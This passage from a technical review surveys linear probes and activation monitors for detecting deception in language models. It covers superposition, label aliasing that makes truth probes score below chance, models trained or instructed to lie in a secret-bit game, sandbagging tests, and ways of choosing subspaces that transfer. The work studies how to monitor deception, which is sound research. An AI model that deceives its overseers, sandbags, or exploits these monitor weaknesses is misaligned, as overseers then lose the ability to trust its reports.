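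The context was easier to decode at the baseline stage, before the word appeared. Decoding accuracy was then about 0.90 in sessions without inference and 0.93 in sessions with it, and parallelism rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. A monitor for a property that a model carries between turns might therefore work better at the end of the previous turn than in the middle of an answer.

Some of the difference in geometry between the two groups of sessions could come from model size. Larger models showed inference more often (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.83), so the two groups probably contain different mixtures of models.

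Two training experiments avoid this problem by comparing the same models before and after training. Fine-tuning on transcripts of the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and parallelism for context from 0.481 to 0.638. Zeng and Wang then trained models only to make the shifts for each variable parallel, without a language-modelling objective, which raised the share to 43.2%. Applying the constraint to the higher layers improved accuracy after a context change by 0.206, but applying it to the lower layers had no significant effect.

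These results suggest that parallel coding helps the models infer the context. However, the constraint used the true context labels to sort the activations, so training may also have taught the models to recognise the context. A control with the same labels and a different geometric target could separate the two effects.

### Single entries of an activation

Some researchers look for meaning in individual entries of the activation rather than in directions. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether these entries are special. They ran 627 sentences through 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters, with one as the reference. For each entry in one model, they found the most correlated entry in another and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Then they randomly rotated the activations, which preserves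 all distances but mixes the entries.

The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 comparisons. The original entries also matched brain recordings and linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than rotated ones did. But the best possible rotation did much better than the original entries on every comparison. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes partially canonical. An entry carries more meaning than a random direction, but most of the structure lies along other directions. The advantage of the original entries grew during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it.

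dPCA and LDA, with the penalties described earlier, give the same scores whether or not someone rotates the activations first. They cannot exploit any meaning in the entries. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which favours probes with few nonzero weights, could do so. De Varda and colleagues did find that readouts of linguistic features relied on fewer entries in the original activations than in rotated ones. Given how small the advantage in alignment is, a deception probe would probably gain little.

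### More features than dimensions

A model may need to represent far more features of a text than its activations have dimensions. It can do so by storing the features along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions are not all orthogonal, and a decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy.

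Superposition differs from the mixed selectivity that neuroscientists find in cortex, though the two are easy to confuse. If two features each lie along the axis of one neuron and we rotate both by 45°, each neuron then responds to both features, which is mixed selectivity. There is no superposition, because the features are still at right angles. Nonlinear mixed selectivity adds dimensions to the activity, which lets a linear readout learn more rules, whereas in superposition the number of dimensions is fixed and the model fits in more features than dimensions, which causes interference.

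The two ideas also assume different data. In the monkey experiments, every task variable has a value on every trial, whereas superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, f₁ and f₂, stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that treats positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂ fails only when both are present. If each feature is present in 5% of examples, this decoder explains about 95% of the variance of each, while the best linear decoder never explains more than 50%, however rare the features are.

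This matters for demixing because the two features lie on the same line (θ = 0). It also complicates crossed designs. In a balanced dataset, each feature is present in half of the examples and both are present in a quarter, so the decoder that worked on rare features explains none of the variance. Crossed data can therefore produce interference that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

For a linear probe with weights w, the score splits into three parts:

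w·x = (w·a₁)f₁ + Σ_{j>1} (w·a_j)f_j + w·noise

Here f₁ is the strength of the target feature, the other f_j are the strengths of the other features, and a_j is the direction of feature j. The middle part is cross-talk. Demixing can make w·a_j small for labelled variables but doesn't guarantee this for the others.

Suppose activations with 4,096 entries represent 40,960 features, each with a direction of length 1. A bound in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that the squared dot products between one feature's direction and all the others add up to at least 9 on average. If the sum is at this minimum, and each of the other features is present in one example in a thousand with a strength of +1 or −1, a probe that reads a feature along its own direction picks up cross-talk with a standard deviation of about 0.09. This is small compared with a signal of 1, and removing ten labelled features would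 hardly change it.

False alarms at a strict threshold come from features that are not orthogonal to the deception direction. A single unlabelled feature at 60° to that direction adds 0.5 to the score whenever it is present. LDA can correct for such a feature without a label, but neither LDA nor dPCA can correct for one that never occurs in the training data, so it first affects the scores after deployment.

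Methods that need no labels might find such features, but they also have problems. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Bayones and colleagues describe sparse component analysis, which finds signals that are active only briefly in neural recordings. This method requires the signals to lie along orthogonal dimensions, so it cannot separate more signals than the space has dimensions.

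### dPCA on written stories

The nearest application of dPCA to language-model vectors is in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*. About 950 people retold Cinderella and described a daily routine. The researchers divided each text into short statements and used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each one into a vector of 1,536 numbers. They sorted each narrative's statements into 10 time bins and averaged the vectors over participants. They then used dPCA to split the averages into one part for time and another for the kind of narrative, including its interaction with time.

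The held-out test on TinyStories described earlier used 10,000 stories, each cut into six segments. Using the time axis to predict which half of a story a segment came from was 62.9% accurate (p = 0.008). Using the axis for the kind of narrative was 53.8% accurate, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.44).

The time axis generalized somewhat to new material, and the control gave the expected result. But a score of 62.9% is modest when guessing gives 50%. The significance test compared the axis only with random shufflings of its own weights, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. The fit also used only 20 averages, 10 for each kind of narrative, in 1,536 dimensions. With so few averages, many different axes fit the data equally well, and the result depends heavily on the penalty.

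The embedding model summarises the meaning of a finished statement, whereas an activation monitor reads a model that is still producing text, with a new activation at every layer and token. People wrote the narratives, so the vectors contain no decision or intention of the model that computed them. Progress through a story is also visible in the words, but a monitor is most useful when deception is not visible in the text. Finally, no later computation in the embedding experiment uses the time axis. In a working model, researchers can change the activation along an axis and observe whether the answer changes.

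### From small tasks to deployed models

*Transformers learn factored representations* says only that its findings plausibly extend to large models. It argues that a model trained on enormous amounts of text has far more factors to track, so it gains far more by storing them separately. That argument is reasonable for the number of dimensions, but the small models had room to make everything orthogonal because they had 120 or 480 entries for a code that needs 10. A deployed model with more features than entries doesn't have enough room to do this.

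The experiment with random tokens is another reason for caution, because the models began with a factored code and added dimensions later, when the links between processes were strong enough to matter. In ordinary text, deception is linked to role-play, instructions and motives. A deployed model has trained for far more than a few hundred steps, so it may have learned how these variables interact.

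Some evidence from larger models supports separation. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B lists that paired places with the capital or the telephone code of their country, without naming the country. One group of two attention heads represented the country in much the same way for both types of answer. When the researchers copied this group's output from a prompt about telephone codes into one about capitals, the capital of the first prompt's country was among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time. The model therefore uses the separated variable. The 2-billion-parameter version had a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism. But the researchers found this separation in the outputs of two heads, before the model adds them to everything else in the residual stream, where most monitors read.

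A large model does not necessarily keep variables in separate subspaces either. In the study of six framings by Li and colleagues, average probe accuracy rose from 0.63 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.00 in the largest, but was only 0.74 in Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. A result from one model family may not hold in another of similar size, so developers have to measure the angle between deception and a nuisance variable in the model they plan to monitor.

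## When the training labels cannot tell two variables apart

A probe can learn the wrong variable even if the model keeps the two variables in separate directions. This happens when their labels agree on every training example, because nothing in the training data favours one variable over the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. Aliasing can cause a truth probe that works on honest answers to score below chance when the model deceives, even if the model still represents the truth. Jayabahu therefore questions the common inference from such scores that the model has hidden or erased the truth.

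### A game with a secret bit

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag equals 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one letter, using a code in the prompt such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their order change randomly between trials, so neither value is tied to a particular letter across many trials.

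Each trial has four labels. The table shows them for an ally and a rival when the bit is 1 and the code is the one above.

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| action | the value the model should report under the rules | 1 | 0 |
| token | whether the correct letter for that value is alphabetically first (0) or second (1) | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| emitted | the value the model actually reports | depends on the model | depends on the model |

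The random code separates token from action, but truth and action are always equal on ally trials, and emitted equals both if the model makes no mistakes with allies. A probe trained only on ally trials could therefore learn the bit, the prescribed answer or the answer the model is about to give. A developer who has many honest answers and no confirmed lies has a similar problem.

Jayabahu trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer on the activation just before the answer. Ally-fitted probes were trained only on ally trials, and mixed probes on both ally and rival trials. Both were tested on new rival trials. Some models learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, which usually gave a reward of +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for lying to a rival, with penalties for the opposite answers. Others were instructed to lie to rivals.

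### Two names for one probe

Suppose we train two probes on ally trials, one to predict truth and the other to predict action. Both get the same activations and labels, so they end up with the same weights, and their scores match on every rival trial.

Let a be the AUROC for truth on rival trials, which is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores above a random trial with bit 0. On rival trials, action is 1 − truth, so changing the label from truth to action swaps the two groups. The AUROC for action is then the chance that a trial with bit 0 scores above a trial with bit 1. If ties count as half, this is 1 − a, and therefore

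AUROC for truth + AUROC for action = 1

The equation holds for every model and layer, whatever the model answers. Jayabahu confirmed it for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, which only shows that the code works. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rivals can equally be described as a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9, and the training data give no reason to prefer either description.

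### How an aliased probe inverts

The value of a depends on how the activations represent the bit and the answer, so the equation alone does not determine it. To illustrate this with the earlier example of four conditions, let s now be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let r still be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The interaction sr then gives the prescribed answer, since it equals s for an ally and −s for a rival. The first entry of the activation holds the bit, the second holds the user's role, and the third holds the prescribed answer at twice the strength.

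Among allies, the average activation is (1, 1, 2) when the bit is 1 and (−1, 1, −2) when it is 0. Half the difference between these averages is (1, 0, 2), so a probe built from that difference reads along this direction.

| Bit | User | Average activation | Score along (1, 0, 2) | Score along (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ally | (1, 1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | ally | (−1, 1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| 1 | rival | (1, −1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
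| 0 | rival | (−1, −1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The ally-fitted probe separates the two bits by 10 points among allies but ranks them in the wrong order among rivals. If we average over the two roles first, the effects of role and prescribed answer cancel, leaving the direction (1, 0, 0), which is right for both roles.

The formula for the colour probe trained on squares also gives the general rule here. Let u now be the effect of the bit on the activation and w the effect of the interaction. When u and w are orthogonal, the probe inverts if w is longer than u. In the example, u has squared length 1 and w has squared length 4, so the gap among rivals is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −3/5 of the gap among allies.

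LDA measures the lengths of u and w relative to the noise in their directions. A prescribed answer with the smaller effect can therefore still invert the probe if the model represents it with little noise.

A small change in the activations can reverse the ranking. Suppose the truth effect has length 1 and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ally-fitted probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on rivals if the interaction has length 0.9, but only 0.02 if it has length 1.1. The probe is practically perfect on allies in both cases, so testing it on more ally trials would not reveal the difference.

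### Which models inverted

A version of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had a mean AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs, while the mixed probe had 1.000 in all three. Jayabahu found the same contrast in four other reward-trained setups with almost perfect play, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, with ally-fitted AUROCs between 0.000 and 0.056. Inversion also occurred without reward training, in Gemma and Qwen models that were only instructed to deceive, where the AUROCs were 0.015 and 0.019.

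The results depended heavily on the layer. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed probe was perfect from layer 4 onwards. The ally-fitted probe worked up to layer 16, then began to fail in the mid-20s. In one run, its AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. This would follow from the rule above if the effect of the answer outgrew the effect of the bit as the model prepared to respond.

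Two reward-trained models did not invert. Their ally-fitted AUROCs were 0.815 (Llama) and 0.969 (Mistral-7B), and both appeared to lie to rivals about half the time. Jayabahu split the trials by the secret bit and found that each model gave every rival the same answer. The Llama model, for example, always said the bit was 1, which was a lie whenever the bit was 0.

These exceptions suggest that the ally-fitted probes read a mixture of the bit and the model's own answer. A probe for the prescribed answer should have inverted here too, because the prescribed answer to a rival was still the opposite of the bit. The model's own answer was the same for all rivals, so it could not affect their ranking, and even a small weight on the bit would have put them in the right order.

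A Mistral model instructed to deceive also fits this interpretation. It lied to every rival but told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so its answers hardly matched the training labels. The probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.970 on rivals. Jayabahu does not report the direct test, which would compare action with emitted on trials where the model broke the rules.

An initial difference between reward-trained and instructed deception probably reflected how reliably the models played. On a simpler version of the game, in which the model answered with the digit itself, the ally-fitted AUROC was 0.000 for a reward-trained Llama model and at least 0.985 for an instructed one. But the instructed model lied to rivals on only 73.5% of trials and sometimes gave allies wrong answers. In eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that all played perfectly, the AUROC was 0.000 for both kinds of training.

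This ambiguity was known earlier. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one arithmetic task, the models had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or the model's output.

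On Bob's prompts, the probes still mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which the AUROC's margin over 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. They found that probes on later layers transferred less predictably.

Aliasing thus makes inversion possible but not inevitable, and reading an earlier layer can sometimes avoid it. The rule for choosing the layer needs no examples of deception, but a model may not yet have computed the truth at an early layer.

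### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Researchers often compare prompts by training a new probe for each one. Any difference in the scores can then come from the activations, the probe or both. Jayabahu tested this with 15 versions of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, using the game with digits. The mildest asked the model to consider whether revealing the value to a rival was wise, and the strictest required it to lie to rivals every time. The model's weights stayed the same.

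A probe was trained on ally trials under one version, then frozen and tested on the other 14. Its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When Jayabahu refitted the probe on ally trials for each version, the range was 0.080 to 1.000. The frozen and refitted probes differed most under the strictest instruction. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

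The bit was still readable with the frozen probe, along a direction learned under another prompt, so the refitted result doesn't show that strict instructions made the model hide the bit. The amount of lying doesn't explain the refitted result either. Under another version of the instructions, the model lied to rivals almost as often (80.3% of trials, against 80.5%), yet the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.998.

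In the four-condition example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) both classify allies perfectly but give opposite classifications for every rival. If a new prompt slightly strengthens the effect of the answer, refitting can move the probe from one kind of direction to the other. The choice of training prompts also mattered in an analysis of about 2,000 deception probes cited by Jayabahu. All the probes were scored on the same data, and the pair of instructions used for training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC.

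Frozen probes can fail too. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game described above to a version in which the model had to infer the bit, and the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000. A low frozen score and a high refitted score suggest that the information moved to another direction. The results for the strictest instruction show the opposite pattern.

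### What a below-chance score reveals about lost information

Reversing the sign of a score with an AUROC of 0.006 gives an AUROC of 0.994, so the activations on those trials must contain something closely related to the truth. If the information had disappeared, the AUROC would be about 0.5. Even an AUROC of 0.5 would only show that this one direction doesn't carry the information.

Reversing the direction's sign doesn't repair the monitor. In the example, (−1, 0, −2) ranks the rivals correctly but ranks the allies incorrectly. We would need to know when the model deceives to know when to reverse the score.

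A below-chance score doesn't prove that the model kept a separate record of the truth, either. If the model always lies to rivals, its answer reveals the bit, so a probe that reads only the answer would get every rival case backwards. The mixed probe is better evidence because the bit is an XOR of the answer and the user's role, and no weighted sum of those two variables could fit the mixed training labels. A probe that does fit them must use something else in the activations.

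At the final layer, the cosine between the ally-fitted and mixed directions was 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models. It would have been −1 if the mixed probe were the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so the results don't directly confirm that one direction worked for both roles.

The mixed probes had two advantages besides the separated labels. They trained on about 700 examples, while the ally-fitted probes trained on about 350, and half of their examples were labelled rival trials like those in the test. A shortage of data is unlikely to have reversed the ranking almost perfectly, especially as the ally-fitted probes worked at earlier layers with the same number of examples. But without a comparison on equal amounts of data, we can't tell how much each advantage contributed.

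The most serious limitation is that the bit is written in the prompt. A mixed probe with perfect accuracy may be reading a retained copy of the prompt, whereas a deception monitor often has to detect a truth that appears nowhere in the text. Jayabahu therefore built a harder version. A prompt might give queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and define the bit as 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts reverse the rule, so the bit depends on both the numbers and the rule.

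In Gemma-2-9B with instructions to deceive, the mixed probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and perfectly from layer 24. Other probes already classified which number was larger and which rule applied perfectly at layers 8 and 16. This delay is good evidence that the mixed probe was not reading a copied value at the later layers. A probe trained on two prompt templates also reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two new templates from layer 28 onwards. In two tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed probe reached only 0.872 and 0.958 at the final layer.

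Inversion was much weaker in this version. The ally-fitted AUROC fell to 0.374 in a Gemma model and 0.285 in a Qwen model. Both models lied to rivals on only some trials and gave allies some wrong answers. Three attempts to teach models this version through rewards failed. Near-total inversion has therefore appeared only where the prompt stated the bit.

A readable variable may also have no influence on the answer. Jayabahu tested this by adding multiples of each probe's direction to the activation. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In an instructed Gemma model, on rival trials where the bit was 1, the ally-fitted direction could move the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The ally-fitted direction, though the worse truth probe, thus affected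 the answer more, as one would expect if it partly read the answer.

Inversion can also appear suddenly during training. In three runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of the ally-fitted probe at the final layer stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals on more than 90% of trials. It then collapsed over a few checkpoints (saved versions of the model), while probes on middle layers stayed at 0.86 or higher. A developer who monitored only the final layer could easily have thought the model had just learned to hide the truth.

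Such failures can have causes other than aliasing, and Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains other published failures. For example, the poor results in *Did you lie?* on models trained to lie could occur because the information is lost, because it is encoded along a new direction, or because a shift puts most scores on one side of the threshold. Training a new probe on labelled lies from those models would help distinguish these explanations.

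### Truth under deceptive instructions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used factual statements instead of a stated bit. They asked models whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true or false, with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 97% with the honest instruction and 10% with the deceptive one, so it usually followed both instructions.

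Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under all three prompts. At layer 16 of the Llama model, one type of probe was 83% accurate with the honest instruction, 86% with the neutral prompt and 79% with the deceptive one. Long and colleagues suggest that the model preserves the facts and changes its answer at a late stage.

The probes can't establish this, because each prompt had its own probe. The instructed answer matches the truth under the honest prompt and is its opposite under the deceptive prompt. Within either prompt, a probe for the truth and a probe for the answer would therefore perform equally well, differing at most in sign. Training a probe on the honest prompt and testing it on the deceptive one without retraining would distinguish the two variables. If the probe tracked the truth, its predictions would contradict the model's answers.

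Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to measure how the instructions changed the activations. The average features under honest and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 throughout the Llama model. The deceptive prompt changed them much more, mostly between layers 10 and 16. But these averages include both true and false statements, so they mainly capture the effect of the instruction. The words "dishonest" and "deceptive" could cause a large shift without changing how the model represents truth. Evidence of a flip would have to come from the interaction between instruction and truth, meaning a change in the difference between true and false statements.

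### Aliasing in published lie detectors

Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions have a similar ambiguity. Their label records which instruction the model received, and researchers would like it to mean that the model lied. Suppose that both instructions are equally common, and that the model lies with probability h under the honest instruction and d under the deceptive one. The two labels agree when the model gives an honest answer under the honest instruction or lies under the deceptive one, so the rate of agreement is

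½[(1 − h) + d]

Jayabahu measured the agreement rate between the two labels on rival trials. The rate was 1, which is perfect aliasing, for a Gemma model that obeyed every instruction, and 0.785 for a Llama model with h = 0.118 and d = 0.688. To test which label a probe follows, researchers need trials where the two labels disagree. Getting at least 25 of these takes about 500 trials when the agreement rate is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99.

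Gemma disobeyed often enough for a test when the instructions were worded in five ways. Jayabahu trained each probe on four wordings and tested whether it could tell lies from disobedient honest answers under the fifth. Only two wordings produced enough of both for this test. The final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, so one probe ranked the lies slightly above the honest answers and the other ranked them far below.

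The formatting test by von Klinski and colleagues, in which the correct answer breaks a rule and the wrong answer follows it, reveals aliasing in many other probes. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this test. The exception reached 0.956, but its AUROC on the role-play data was only 0.196, meaning it usually ranked true and false answers in the wrong order.

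A larger training set did not prevent the problem. One probe was trained on 129,776 responses that either repeated or contradicted information in the system prompt, so truth and agreement with the prompt coincided in its training data. The labels did not determine which of the two the probe learned, and its AUROC on the formatting test varied by model: 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B.

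Adding examples that separate the variables helped much more. Von Klinski and colleagues included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly in the training data for their new probe. The AUROC on the formatting test was 0.105 without these questions and 1.000 with them, even when the training data left out chemical elements. Because the researchers designed these questions to separate truth from obedience, the improvement from 0.885 to 0.975 on answers given under the same character prompt is more informative.

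Researchers also have to decide what the label should mean when variables conflict. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and labeled true statements after this prompt as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it had partly learned truth with the sign reversed.

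A probe trained on this data together with ordinary statements and other kinds of lies scored high on all of them. It must classify a true statement as honest in one context and as a lie in another, so it can't be relying on factual truth alone. Von Klinski and colleagues would label the same true statement honest in both contexts. Both definitions of lying are defensible, but they require different probes.

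Separating the variables that researchers have thought of may leave others confounded. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for confounding variables. The tests cover obedience to instructions, the probability of the answer and the beliefs of the character the model plays. But the same probe had an AUROC of 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Some other variable that the three tests did not detect was probably reversing the ranking.

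## Choosing a subspace that transfers to new situations

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the activations often still contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the role-play scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and applied it to three other tests. Its AUROC was 0.706 on the trader's reports, 0.874 on the later requests to confirm and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labels from each test reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, despite being limited to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The role-play data therefore contained useful directions, but training on role-play gave them the wrong weights for the other tests.

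One remedy is to limit which directions the probe can use. Suppose that lies in the training data raise component A, which tracks a turn of phrase, by 3, and component B, which tracks evasiveness, by 1. Each component has independent noise with variance 1. LDA gives them weights of 3 and 1, and the probe's AUROC on the training data is 0.99. In a new setting, lies lower A by 1 but still raise B by 1. The probe's AUROC falls to 0.33 because A has three times the weight of B. A probe limited to B has an AUROC of 0.76 in both settings, which is worse on the training data but better in the new setting. However, the developer has to know which component to drop before seeing any labels from the new setting.

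### Picking principal components

Yoo and Skapars averaged the layer-15 activations over each response, rescaled every entry, and ran PCA on the 231 role-play responses that were clearly honest or deceptive. They kept the first 100 components and looked for a subset on which a probe would transfer.

A greedy search tested how well any subset could do. It started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the new test, stopping when the gain was 0.001 or less. The probe's weights always came from role-play data, but the search used labels from the test to choose components, so the result is an upper bound and not a usable method. The search selected only 8 to 15 components on average. The resulting probes reached AUROCs of 0.929 on trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to those of probes trained on those tests.

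Simple rules did not find these components. Taking the same number of components with the most variance worked only for the requests to confirm, where the ordinary probe already did well. Taking those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as well as using the full activation. The 15 components with the largest weights and the 13 that the greedy search chose for trading reports had only component 6 in common. Ten of the 15 were among the first 12 components, while 8 of the 13 came after the 50th.

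Yoo and Skapars then used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to choose components. For each component, they gave it the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe how the two groups differed and to rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings for surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component was rated above 6, and 19 were rated 6 in both runs.

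| Probe trained on role-play | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judge's selection closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on trading reports, and 25% on sandbagging. It closed 76% and 21% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the probes trained on the tests. The selection also did much better on both tests than the 19 components with the most variance, so the gain did not come merely from using fewer features.

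### Why the judge helped less with sandbagging

The two gaps were almost equal (0.223 and 0.226), so the difference is not an artefact of the percentages. Yoo and Skapars attribute it to sandbagging being the test least like the training data. Sandbagging may be less similar because a model can do it without denying anything. The judge gave top ratings to contrasts such as denying or deflecting versus giving details, and to hedged, defensive wording. A trader who hides a tip is likely to write like this, as are many characters in the role-play scenarios, but a model that sandbags only has to give a worse answer.

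This can't be the whole explanation, because the greedy search chose two of the denial components, 57 and 62, for both tests. In both cases it also chose component 9, which the judge rated 3 because it seemed to contrast talk of medical leave and project status. A component can evidently transfer even when its description sounds irrelevant.

Reversed signs are another possible cause. Yoo and Skapars also tried the components that best separated the classes in each test, again with weights from role-play. This probe scored below chance on sandbagging. The components separated sandbagging from honest answers, so at least some of the role-play weights must have had the wrong sign. A judge given only role-play examples can identify a component as relevant to deception, but it cannot tell that the sign will change.

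All these results come from one layer of one model and one training set. Yoo and Skapars also did not change the chosen components inside the model to check that they carry what the judge described.

### Persona axes

Another way to find a subspace is to build it from separate data designed to bring out the behaviour. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) did this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* by having a model play honest and deceptive characters. They reasoned that a language model infers what sort of character is speaking and continues in that character, so the character may be more stable across situations than the wording of any particular lie.

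Mahadik and Skapars used eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a "plausible denier", seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker, and the default assistant. Each character answered the same ten questions under two versions of its instructions. The questions were about omission, such as whether to include earlier warnings when handing over a project. For each character, they averaged the layer-14 activations over all its answers to get one vector. They then subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran PCA. They built a second set of axes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from five flattering and five critical characters.

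The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. Without further training, it also separated honest from deceptive responses better than chance on existing datasets. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on the first three components, using one dataset at a time, and tested them on the others. They used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. On Llama 3.2 3B, these probes did better than probes on the full activation for most pairs of training and test sets. The largest gains were for pairs that had transferred poorly, while some pairs that had already transferred well got worse. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Probes on the full activation transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and using the persona components improved transfer between the groups.

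Some of this improvement could come from fitting fewer weights. The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, and a probe on three components has only three weights and a constant, while a probe on the full activation has thousands of weights. Mahadik and Skapars included random directions and PCA on the training data as controls for this reason, but their main conclusion is only about the improvement over full activations.

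The default assistant lay close to the honest characters, so the first component may partly measure how far the model is from its usual character. A monitor built on it could then flag harmless fiction, as the instruction-pair probes did. To test this, researchers could add honest characters with unusual voices and deceptive ones who sound like the assistant.

### Contrasting paraphrases with changes of meaning

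In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) look for directions along which activations change with a text's meaning but not with its wording. They start with a prompt and write some variants that paraphrase it and others that change its meaning. They then subtract the original prompt's activation from each variant's to see how the rewrite moved the activation.

Let S_p be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the paraphrases, where Δ is the movement, and let S_c be the same average over the edits that change the meaning. The method finds the directions v with the largest ratio

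vᵀS_c v / vᵀ(S_p + εI)v

The numerator is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes. The denominator is the same average for paraphrases, plus a small constant ε that works like λ in LDA. Dasgupta and colleagues keep the subspace spanned by the top few directions and treat the rest of the activation as nuisance variation.

With a single change of meaning, the method's best direction is (S_p + εI)⁻¹Δ, which is LDA's formula with the scatter from paraphrases in place of the scatter within classes. In the toy example, suppose the edits we want to ignore move the activation by (2, −1) and the edits we want to detect move it by (2, 1). With a very small ε, the method gives (1, 2), the same decoder that dPCA found. With ε = 1, it gives (2, 3), which still picks up some of the movement we want to ignore.

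Dasgupta and colleagues found that changes in meaning moved the activation mostly outside the directions in which paraphrases moved it, and that this separation was stronger at some depths than at others. Changing the activation within the subspace also affected the model's output. They also used the subspace to accurately identify which model a set of activations came from. They did not test a deception probe.

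For a deception monitor, paraphrases would cover only some of the nuisance variables. Topic, fictional setting and the user's instructions are part of the meaning, so the method would keep them. A developer would instead need one set of edits that changes whether the answer is a lie and another that changes everything else. Writing the second set requires a list of nuisance variables, and dPCA requires a similar list.

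### Truth and negation

*Truth is Universal* is an early and successful attempt to separate a target from an interaction. It identifies a general truth direction and a second direction that reverses for negated statements.

*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) gives the recipe for finding these directions. Let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let π be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Least squares then fits

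x − μ = τ·t_G + τπ·t_P + noise

where μ is the average activation. When all four combinations are equally common, t_G is the main effect of truth and t_P is its interaction with negation, the same parts that dPCA would separate. A further direction distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, and a logistic regression on two projected scores makes the final decision. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* was 95% accurate on simple lies and 82% accurate on more complex ones, which beat an earlier method by 12% and 11%.

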